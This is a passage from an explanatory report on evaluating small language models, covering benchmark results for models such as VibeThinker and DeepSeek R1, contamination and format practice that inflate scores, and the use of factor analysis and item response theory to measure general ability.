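| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 36.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 |
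| Phi-4 Reasoning | 14.7 billion | 63.1 | 43.8 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (first version) | 671 billion | 70.0 | 41.7 | 71.5 |

VibeThinker-1.5B beat DeepSeek R1, which is more than 400 times its size, by 4.4 points on AIME 2025 and lost to it by 24.8 points on GPQA Diamond. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the lead is little more than one problem. VibeThinker-1.5B also led on HMMT 2025 and, by half a point, on AIME 2024. The gap on GPQA Diamond is about 49 of 198 questions, far too many to be explained by chance. These results suggest that the small model roughly matched R1 in competition mathematics and was clearly weaker in science.

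Xu and colleagues suggest that small models may be inherently limited in broad knowledge. This is plausible, but GPQA Diamond is not the best evidence for it, because its questions require reasoning as well as facts. Inkling Small scored at least as high on GPQA Diamond as the much larger model in its family, even though it recalled fewer facts.

The follow-up model, VibeThinker-3B, scored 70.2, almost as high as R1. It has twice as many parameters as the first model, but SmolLM3 is the same size and scored only 41.7. Better training, including practice on science questions, probably explains much of the improvement, so the first model's weakness cannot have come from its size alone. The starting model scored 16.4, below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of VibeThinker-1.5B's 30-point gain over it may come from giving readable answers.

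An experiment with VibeThinker-3B gives better support for separating reasoning from knowledge, because the parameters did not change. The model made 32 attempts at each problem and listed five key claims from each attempt. It then checked the claims itself, and the final answer came from a vote in which each attempt counted as:

weight of an attempt = (share of its claims that passed the check)⁵

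An attempt with four sound claims out of five counts only a third as much as one with five. On HMMT 2025, this procedure cut the share of wrong answers from 10.7% to 4.6%. On GPQA Diamond it barely helped, with a drop from 29.8% to 27.1%. A model can often catch a slip in its own algebra, but if it has never learned a fact, all 32 attempts are likely to lack it. (GPQA questions may also be harder to check for other reasons.)

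Extra reasoning takes time, which matters on a phone. Xu and colleagues allowed VibeThinker-1.5B up to 40,000 tokens per reply. A reply that long would take 22 minutes at 30 tokens per second.

### A puzzle solver that is not a language model

The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as VibeThinker-1.5B. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung introduced it in 2025 in *Less Is More*, which is unrelated to the paper of the same title about the mobile game. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. On a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, the model scored 8%. Most language models at the time scored lower on both, including DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

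The Tiny Recursive Model is a single network with two layers. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes how it keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers, and repeatedly updates them in turn. The repetition seems to matter more than the details of the network. An analysis of the model's predecessor, a larger puzzle solver, found that its ARC results came mainly from repeatedly refining the answer.

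The Tiny Recursive Model also uses repeated computation to make up for a lack of parameters, but it is very narrow. It takes a grid as input and produces a grid as output. It can't read a question or write a sentence, and it has no store of facts about the world.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) lists three main aids to the model's performance on grid puzzles: training on many altered copies of each puzzle, correcting the draft answer at many stages during training, and combining many attempts at test time. Altered copies are easy to produce because a puzzle usually still makes sense after someone rotates the grids or swaps the colours, but there is no equally simple way to make thousands of new questions about tax law.

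The Tiny Recursive Model had higher ARC scores in 2025 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although only Gemini could help with a letter or explain a medical term. A high score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore not enough to establish general ability, though it can be evidence of it in language models if a general factor links their scores on different benchmarks.

Language models have since become much better at such tests. Raschka (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the newer ARC-AGI-3. Tiny puzzle solvers have improved too. Liu (2026) reports in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* that another 7-million-parameter model scored 97.9% on very hard Sudoku puzzles and 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Liu also found that looped models can overwrite correct deductions on later passes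 and even undo a finished solution. More computation helps with reasoning only if the model keeps what it has already worked out, which Liu's design is meant to ensure.

### When a specialised model is the right choice

A model with uneven abilities can still be a good one. Rosenblat (2026), in *When Smaller Models Win*, uses chess to argue for specialised AI. A chess program doesn't need any knowledge of chemistry. Similarly, a developer who wants an app to check answers to algebra problems may do better with VibeThinker-1.5B than with a model that is stronger in science. VibeThinker's low GPQA score would have almost no effect on the app's users.

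A model's uneven abilities are a fault only if its developers claim it is generally capable, and Xu and colleagues mostly avoid that claim. They released VibeThinker-1.5B to show what small models can do in reasoning and did not present it as ready for practical use. They describe its successor as a complement to large general models, not a replacement for them. Beating DeepSeek R1 on AIME does not show that a model is better overall.

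But a specialised task can require abilities that a benchmark in the same subject doesn't test. A mathematics tutor has to explain methods to a 14-year-old and find the line where a pupil went wrong. AIME tests neither skill, because its answers are whole numbers. VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of 128 attempts at problems from recent programming contests, which is good evidence that it can write short programs to a clear specification. But maintaining a large app also involves reading other people's code and working out what the users want.

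The choice between two small models can depend on the task. VibeThinker-3B beat Qwen3.5-4B on AIME 2026, 94.3 to 84.0, but lost on GPQA Diamond, 70.2 to 76.2. VibeThinker-3B is the obvious choice for checking competition answers. Qwen3.5-4B looks better for a general science helper that has to work offline, though a developer should still test both models on questions users are likely to ask.

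## How training for a test raises its score

A high score on a mathematics benchmark may mean that a small model is good at mathematics, or only that its training prepared it for that benchmark. Most benchmarks are public, including their answers, and copies appear in the web text that developers collect for training. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at.

### Five routes to a higher score

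Suppose a test asks what three pens cost at $2 each. Training can help a model get the mark in several ways:

- Memorising test items: the model saw this exact question and its answer.
- Training on close copies: it saw the same question about four notebooks.
- Practising the format: it saw thousands of questions on all sorts of subjects that ended with "The answer is" and a number, so it puts its answer where the marking program looks.
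- Learning from a stronger model: it studied a larger model's worked solutions to similar shopping problems.
- Publishing the best of many versions: the developer trained 20 versions, tested them all and released the one with the highest score.

Only memorised items and close copies count as contamination. The other routes can raise a score without a single test question in the training data. This is roughly how far one would expect each gain to carry over:

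| Route | New questions of the same kind | A new format | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising test items | No | Only if the model still recognises the question | No |
| Training on close copies | Partly | Partly, if the model learned the method | Little |
| Practising the format | Yes, in that format | No | Scores rise on other subjects tested the same way, but knowledge does not |
| Learning from a stronger model | Mostly | Partly | Only closely related ones |
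| Publishing the best of many versions | The real part of the lead does, the luck does not | Same | Same |

Developers can search their training data for test questions, but a search for identical strings misses paraphrases, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Even that check would not detect practice with the test's format, or the use of test scores to choose between versions of a model.

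Choosing the version with the highest score can raise the reported result substantially through luck. If 20 equally good versions each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on a 198-question test, the standard error of each score is 3.6 points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true level, or nearly 57%. In practice, the versions share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

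### New problems for an old test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a test built to find out how much contamination had inflated scores on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. The team paid people to write new problems like those in GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team dropped any problem on which the answers differed. It also dropped some to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

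The new test seems to be about as hard as GSM8K. When people tried to pick out one new problem from among four GSM8K problems, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones.

Many models nevertheless did worse on the new problems. These are some of the smaller ones, with drops calculated from unrounded scores:

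| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9% | 47.6% | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 18.5% | 17.0% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

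The main prompt contained worked examples from GSM8K's practice problems. Most of the drops were smaller with a second prompt, which used examples from elsewhere and worded the answer differently. For scores near 50%, the margin of error on a drop is about 4 points either way. With the second prompt, only Yi-6B-Chat and Phi-1.5 in this table clearly did worse on the new problems. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single row, because most models scored lower on the new problems even though people found them no harder.

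Zhang and colleagues also checked whether memorisation explained the drops. A model trained on a text usually assigns it a higher probability, and models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability tended to drop more. But the rank correlation was only 0.36, and some models did not fit the pattern. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B trained for mathematics, dropped by 7.2 points despite assigning GSM8K a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data conveyed how to solve GSM8K problems without containing the problems themselves. They also suggest that some developers collected data similar to the benchmark or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

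Even an inflated score can reflect a large real gain. Math-Shepherd scored 43.5 points higher than the original Mistral 7B on GSM8K and 39.0 points higher on the new problems in GSM1k, so about nine tenths of the improvement carried over. This is good evidence that training on similar problems teaches a small model to solve more of them, though these tests don't measure other abilities.

### Changing the names and numbers

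Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the altered versions. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers took the results as a hint of contamination and as support for their view that models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

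They were also struck by how much scores varied between versions, with Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores more than 12 points apart. Chance alone can produce such a spread when each version has 100 problems. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores over 50 versions would typically be about 18 points apart.

Later work disputes much of the rest. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. Their analysis allowed for the fact that the 50 variants of a problem share its difficulty, so they do not count as 50 independent problems. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues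 added up the logarithms of the numbers in each problem:

number load = sum of log₁₀(*n*) over the numbers *n* in the problem

A problem with the numbers 6 and 40 has a number load of 2.4, and one with 60 and 400 has a number load of 4.4. The second problem needs the same reasoning but harder arithmetic. After allowing for number load, the researchers could explain half of the remaining significant drops. They also tried four other prompts, which changed the layout of the solution or asked for a short program. Five of the eight affected models no longer showed a significant change with any of these prompts.

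The re-analysis undermines the general claim that models fail when the numbers in a problem are changed because they cannot reason. It does not prove that the other models were free of contamination, since with only 100 original problems it could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

### Giving every model the same practice

Contamination cannot explain all the advantages of newer models either. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They chose November 2023 as the dividing line because, from about then, developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pre-training. To compare models trained with different amounts of computing power, they fitted this equation:

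score = chance level + *a* × max(0, log(computing power) − threshold) + *b* × (1 for a newer model, 0 for an older one)

The newer models' lead at equal computing power, *b*, was about 7 points on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. The older models had gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training. The models' ranks also changed, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU.

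Newer models led on MMLU because they had become better at answering multiple-choice questions with lettered options, not necessarily because they knew more. They had no significant lead on MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag when the researchers used full-text comparison instead of answer letters, but they moved well ahead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag when the options were lettered. Memorising MMLU's answers would not explain this gain, because it would not help a model on other tests.

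The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics examples teaches mathematics as well as format. The newer models' original lead may therefore have been a real difference in ability that the older ones later made up. Comparing models after equal training is also more useful to developers than to users. It indicates which base model has the most potential, but someone installing a finished model on a phone gets it with whatever training its developer gave it.

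Later evidence supports the distinction between knowing a fact and being able to give it in a particular format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a model through training and recorded when it could produce each fact in six formats. Sentence completion worked after 70,000 training steps and multiple choice after 99,000. Of the facts that the model had first shown in another format, 72.3% were also available in multiple choice by the expected time, but only 31.9% in sentence completion. (Multiple choice is easier in one respect, since the model sees the answer.)

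### When training on the test gives no advantage

The usual protection against memorisation is to split a benchmark into practice questions and test questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, examined how much this protects by breaking the rule on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the practice questions, trained other copies on the test questions themselves, and gave both the same test. They measured the difference as follows:

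gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on the practice questions) ÷ score after training on the test

With reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared:

| Benchmark | Parameters | No extra training | Trained on practice questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 3 billion | 62.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| MATH | 7 billion | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
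| GSM8K (school problems) | 3 billion | 83.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| GSM8K | 7 billion | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| HeadQA (healthcare questions) | 3 billion | 55.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| HeadQA | 7 billion | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

A held-out test is supposed to give higher scores to models that learned something general than to models that only learned the practice questions. If a model gains nothing extra from training on the test questions, those questions probably resemble the practice questions so closely that a model that has mastered one set can answer the other. A good score then shows that the model can answer more questions of the same kind, but not that it can answer different ones.

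The training method may be part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer without showing the model a solution to copy, so the model has little to memorise. The gap could therefore be small even on a well-designed test. On HeadQA, the larger model also started with a lower score than the smaller one, which suggests that it had trouble with the format. Some of its 23-point gain may come from practice with the format.

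With ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, models scored higher after training on the test than after training on practice questions. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 17.2% after training on plain answers to the practice questions, 31.0% after training on a teacher model's worked solutions to them, and 40.0% after training on the test. On GSM8K, the three scores were 16.8%, 64.8% and 68.0%. Training on worked solutions therefore carried over to new questions much better than training on plain answers, and on GSM8K it worked almost as well as training on the test. But all these scores are lower than the model's scores before fine-tuning, so they are a poor guide to how well a competent developer could do. On HeadQA, the scores listed for fine-tuning on the test are identical to two decimal places to the scores before fine-tuning, which looks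 like an error.

Chen and colleagues also looked for limits to what models learned through reinforcement learning. They trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on problems that were less and less like these. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on the most similar problems and lost 2.5 on the least similar. On the same tests, the smaller model gained 2.3 points and lost 3.8. Each test had only 80 problems, so the steady decline as the problems became less similar is more informative than the small losses on the least similar ones.

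In another test, the researchers replaced a rule of mathematics with a made-up one, such as a different order of operations. Scores fell from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller model and from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger one. This is weak evidence against the training, because the paper gives no scores for the untrained models on the altered problems, and they might have done just as badly.

### Model size and contamination in medical exams

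Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six companies on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. The larger models scored 8.7 points higher on average. This difference doesn't measure contamination. It also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the paired models differ in age and training. Each smaller model is small only relative to its pair. Four of the six smaller models have 4 to 9 billion parameters, but DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion. When the researchers replaced two large models of unknown size with ones whose size is public, the difference was 7.2 points.

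To test separately for contamination, the researchers first gave each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best model managed this for 26.8% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B for 9.3%, and the smaller models averaged 7.2 percentage points less than their larger counterparts. This gap might mean that small models remember less, but a model could also infer many questions from their options without having seen them, as a good medical student could. Language models reviewed 120 successful reconstructions and judged that 107 could have been inferred this way. They found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original question.

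Models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, though these questions may be easier. Leaving out these questions barely changes the overall results. Llama 3.1 8B falls from 62.8% to 61.6% and Qwen 3.7 Plus from 89.6% to 88.0%, so familiarity with the questions can explain very little of the score gap between small and large models.

In the second test, models had to complete 180 questions after seeing only the first half of each. If they had memorised the wording, telling them which benchmark a question came from should have helped. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the average similarity to the real ending was 22.4 with the benchmark's name and 22.3 without it. Near-exact endings were rare, at 10 out of 2,160 with the name and 4 without it. The researchers therefore found no sign of word-for-word memorisation, though a model could still have learned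 the answers from paraphrased copies.

Changing the question format mattered much more. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% on the three benchmarks where this was possible, and the larger models' lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Lucky guesses account for part of the fall, since correcting the 82.3% for guessing among four options lowers it to about 76%. The remaining 25 points are not a measure of score inflation, because recalling an answer is also harder than recognising one.

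### Are small models' scores more inflated?

A model with fewer parameters has less room to memorise questions, and the reconstruction results are at least consistent with that. This is a reason to expect training for the test to be less of a problem in small models, although people sometimes suspect them in particular of it.

In a rough comparison using the GSM1k results, small models did slightly worse than large ones, but the differences within each group are far larger. Scores on the new problems fell by an average of 2.9 points for the 22 models with up to 8 billion parameters and 2.4 points for the 25 larger models that anyone can download. With the other prompt, the averages were 2.6 and 1.3. Llama 3's score fell by 5.4 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.1 at 70 billion, while Gemma's fell by 1.5 at 2 billion and 4.3 at 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models may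 also have seen GSM8K but can solve new problems anyway. If so, a large model can be more contaminated than a small one and still show a smaller drop.

Narrow training seems to be a better warning sign than size. With the second prompt, Math-Shepherd and DeepSeekMath 7B, both trained for mathematics, had the two largest drops in the study. In the medical study, MedGemma 4B and 27B, medical models of very different sizes, lost the most when the answer options were removed. Developers often train small models narrowly because it is the cheapest way to make them good at something. In an extreme case, the pruned models that developers had repaired mostly with GSM8K data often wrote nonsense on other benchmarks.

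Format practice also makes an unusually large difference to small models, which may otherwise score at chance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, before extra practice, the older models they tested scored above chance on MMLU only if they had been pre-trained with about as much computing power as Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, the amount used to pre-train Pythia 410M was enough.

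### What private, fresh and altered tests can detect

A private test, whose questions are not public, can show whether a model has memorised public test questions. If its own questions are truly new, it can also show some of the benefit a model gained from training on close copies of public ones. It cannot show the effect of practising a format if it shares that format with public tests, and it stops being private once its questions leak. To test models that run only on company servers, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to those companies. They held back a few problems to check for leaks later, and promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. Outsiders also cannot check private questions for mistakes.

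A fresh test consists of questions written after the model's training data was collected. It can be public, but it protects against contamination only in models that already exist. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend releasing new medical questions on a fixed schedule and reporting separate scores for the questions that appeared after each model was trained.

Altered tests keep the structure of a public question but change its details. They are good at detecting a model that has memorised wording or answers. Comparing each question with its own variants also removes many differences in difficulty. But a model that has trained on hundreds of close copies may still do well on the altered questions. Changing the format, for example by removing the answer options, can reveal that a model has practised the format, which new questions in the old format would not reveal.

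With any of these tests, a lower score may simply mean that the new questions are harder. A fairer estimate of inflation subtracts the drop of a model that cannot have seen the old test:

estimated inflation = drop of the suspected model − drop of the clean model

If a suspected model drops by 9 points and a clean one by 6, only 3 points need explaining. The clean model should have similar ability, because harder questions do not affect all models equally. Zhang and colleagues tried such a check with models older than GSM8K, but one of them, GPT-2 XL, scored below 1% on both tests. Scores that low would hide any difference in difficulty, so the comparison with human solvers is better evidence that the two tests are equally hard.

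A lower score on a newer benchmark can easily be mistaken for evidence that scores on an older one were inflated. On MedBullets, the newest of the four medical benchmarks, the smaller models scored 12.3 points lower than on MedQA, an older set of licensing-exam questions, and the larger models scored 7.7 points lower. More inflated MedQA scores among the smaller models would produce this pattern, but the MedBullets questions are modelled on the later stages of the licensing exam and may well be harder. Models may also have seen the MedBullets questions in training, since these have been public since 2022 and models could reconstruct them about as often as the MedQA questions.

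None of these tests can reveal that a version of a model scored well by luck if the developer used the same test to choose it from many versions. Revealing that requires questions that played no part in the choice, such as the four benchmarks that the Olmo 3 team did not use until after the model's release.

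## Whether one general ability explains the scores

Narrow training can raise one score more than others, as it did for VibeThinker-1.5B, whose science results lagged behind its mathematics results. But across large collections of models, those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If a single ability explained this pattern, one number would describe a small model quite well, and a good mathematics score would be a reason to expect good results on other benchmarks.

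### Correlation, components and factors

Five made-up models and three benchmarks are enough to show how statisticians measure such a pattern:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 60 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It compares each model's distance from the average on one benchmark, *x*, with its distance from the average on the other, *y*:

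correlation = sum of (*x* × *y*) ÷ √(sum of *x*² × sum of *y*²)

For mathematics and science this is 900 ÷ √(1,000 × 1,000) = 0.90. Factual recall has a correlation of 0.79 with each of them.

Principal component analysis puts the benchmarks on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Here the weights are almost equal (0.59, 0.59 and 0.56), and this first component accounts for about 89% of the variation in the table. Models A and B get the same component score, −1.87, although A is better at science and B at mathematics. C and D are close, at 0.63 and 0.83, although C recalls far more facts. A component can account for most of the variation and still hide the difference that matters to a particular user.

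The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for:

share = *r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ number of benchmarks

If four benchmarks were unrelated, the first principal component would still explain 25% of the variance in their scores, and chance pushes that share higher when there are few models. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis. They shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models to break any real link between benchmarks, then check whether the first component explains more of the variance in the real scores than in the shuffled ones.

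Factor analysis assumes that each score has a shared part, which comes from one or more hidden factors, and a part specific to that benchmark. In the example, a single factor with loadings of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.83 reproduces the correlations, since 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and 0.95 × 0.83 = 0.79. The square of each loading is the share of that benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for, and these shares average 83%. The first component's share is higher because principal component analysis does not separate out a benchmark's own errors. Kearns points out that the method therefore treats quirks of prompting and formatting as part of the models' abilities.

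### How item response theory estimates ability

Item response theory starts from individual answers instead of benchmark totals. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability *P* that a model answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.
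- *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
- exp is the exponential function, which keeps *P* between 0 and 1.

If a model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 62% when the item's discrimination, *a*, is 0.5, 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2.

Software first estimates *a* and *b* for every item from the answers of many models. It can then estimate a new model's ability by finding the value of θ that makes the model's right and wrong answers most probable. At that value, two totals are equal:

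sum of *a* over the items it got right = sum of *a* × *P* over all the items it took

Suppose a model gets two out of three items right, where each item has *a* = 1 and the difficulties are −1, 0 and 1. Its estimated ability is 0.8, because at that level its chances of getting each item right (86%, 69% and 45%) add up to two. If another model gets two out of three right on items with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, its estimate is 1.8. Both models score 67%, but the second has a higher estimate because its items were harder.

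The formula fits weak models poorly, because *P* falls towards zero as ability drops, while guessing keeps real multiple-choice scores near chance. Kearns uses a three-parameter version that adds a lower limit on *P* for each test.

Item response theory can also be used to find faulty items. If all the items measure the same ability, a model that gets one right should be more likely to get the others right. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, look for items that break this pattern. These items often have a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

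### Choosing different items for each model

A hard item says little about a weak model, and an easy one says little about a strong model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use the two-parameter formula to give each model the items that will reveal most about it. They measure how much an item adds to the precision of an ability estimate:

information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

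With *a* = 1, an item that a model has a 50% chance of getting right provides 0.25 units of information. An item it has a 98% chance of getting right provides 0.02, about a thirteenth as much. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 ÷ √(total information), so 50 items at 50% give an error of about 0.28, and 50 items at 98% give an error of about 1.

Fluid Benchmarking always starts with the same item. After each answer, the software re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item that gives the most information about a model at that level. A wrong answer leads to an easier item and a right answer to a harder one. The test can stop after a fixed number of items or when the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, one model needed about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

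Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 base models. They then tested copies of six other models saved during pre-training, four of which have about 7 billion parameters. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that is meant to measure the same ability. The table gives the average error in places:

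| Items per benchmark | Random items, share correct | Random items, ability estimate | Chosen items, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from estimating ability instead of counting right answers. Choosing the items mainly made the results steadier from one saved copy of a model to the next. It also avoided nearly all the mislabelled questions in MMLU, because their discrimination is low. A random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in a chosen set.

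The method has drawbacks for finished small models. Two models may receive different items, so readers can't compare them item by item. The item estimates also come from older base models and need regular updating. If none of those models solved an item, their results don't show whether it was slightly or far too hard for them.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate ability for each benchmark, which gave better results than fitting one ability for all six benchmarks or several abilities at once. One ability therefore worked well enough within a benchmark, but less well across the suite. The worse results with several abilities are harder to interpret, since 102 models may be too few to estimate that many abilities reliably.

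### What changes when there are several abilities

Under the two-parameter formula, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. That no longer holds if an item depends on two abilities:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Suppose one model has a mathematics ability of 1 and a reading ability of 0, and another has the reverse. On an item with discriminations a₁ = 2 for mathematics and a₂ = 0.5 for reading, and with b = 1, the first model has a 73% chance of answering correctly and the second has a 38% chance. Swapping the two discriminations swaps the chances. Neither model is better in general, and their ranking depends on the mix of items.

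Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for such differences in the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Instead of naming the abilities in advance, they placed models and items on a two-dimensional map and estimated the chance of success from:

ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = model's overall performance + item's easiness − distance between model and item

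Two models with the same overall performance can therefore do well on different items, depending on where they lie on the map.

One pair consists of a version of Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1. The small model got 3,253 items right and the large one 3,239, a difference of only 14. Yet on 2,158 items, one model was right and the other wrong. Chance alone would produce many such disagreements, even between two models with the same single ability, but it can't explain the differences between whole tasks:

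| Task (250 items each) | Phi-3 Mini version | DeepSeek distillation, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective order | 92.0% | 56.0% |
| Object counting | 39.2% | 61.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.6% | 55.6% |

The near-tie in the totals may also be due more to the test conditions than to the models. The data come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored these items by the probability of each answer option, so the reasoning model could not write out its reasoning first.

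Some of the structure on the map has little to do with ability. In Web of Lies, a task with yes-or-no answers, one model got all 122 items right where the answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 where it was "No". Another did exactly the opposite. A statistical program could report this as a second dimension, although the two models may differ only in which answer they tend to give.

Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost from such patterns and recalculated the ranking without that effect. Phi fell from 396th place to 814th, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The typical model moved by 61 places. The new ranking is not necessarily better, because in a separate test of 17 models, the same kind of adjustment lowered the ranking's correlation with one based on full-text comparison from 0.98 to 0.88.

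In all ten trials with a smaller group of 100 models, the map helped predict answers that the researchers had withheld, even after they controlled for the task and the correct answer. So models differ in more than overall performance, but telling whether a given difference is an ability or a habit requires looking at the items.

### How much one factor accounts for

Despite these differences, studies that compare scores across benchmarks have repeatedly found a strong general factor. The largest early study was by Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose work Kearns summarises. They removed near-duplicates from 3,862 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, leaving 591, because hundreds of slightly altered copies of one model would make any pattern look stronger than it is. They expected the benchmarks to divide into abilities known from human psychology, such as reasoning and factual knowledge, but the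 scores better fit a general factor with an average loading of 0.81 and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed results that Artificial Analysis had published for 156 models. A parallel analysis supported a single factor, on which all ten benchmarks loaded above 0.76.

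Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used benchmarks created since 2023, including programming, games and tests with images. All the largest weights in the first component were positive. A borderline second component separated models good at long computer tasks from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end, which gave the paper its title, and several OpenAI models were at the other.

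In Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the 19 models with complete results are mostly large commercial ones.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation from one factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 or later | about 50% |
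| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

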